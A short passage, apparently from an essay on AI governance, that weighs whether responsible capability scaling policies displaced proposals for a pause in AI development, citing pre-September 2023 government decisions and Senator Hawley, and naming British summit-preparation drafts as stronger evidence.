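If scaling policies did not displace a pause, governments that had never heard of them should have neglected a pause just as much. The Italian, Canadian and Chinese decisions made before September 2023 support this. If the policies made it easier to refuse a pause, some official who had been open to one should have lost interest after learning about thresholds. Hawley is the closest example, but he had heard about licensing before he asked about a moratorium.

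Dated drafts from inside government would be stronger evidence than any of this, especially the British papers written between April and September 2023, as officials prepared for the summit. If officials had already rejected a pause before the first mention of responsible capability scaling, the policies came too late to have displaced it. If a pause was still an option at that point and officials dropped it soon afterwards, the critics would have good evidence for their claim, at least for Britain.
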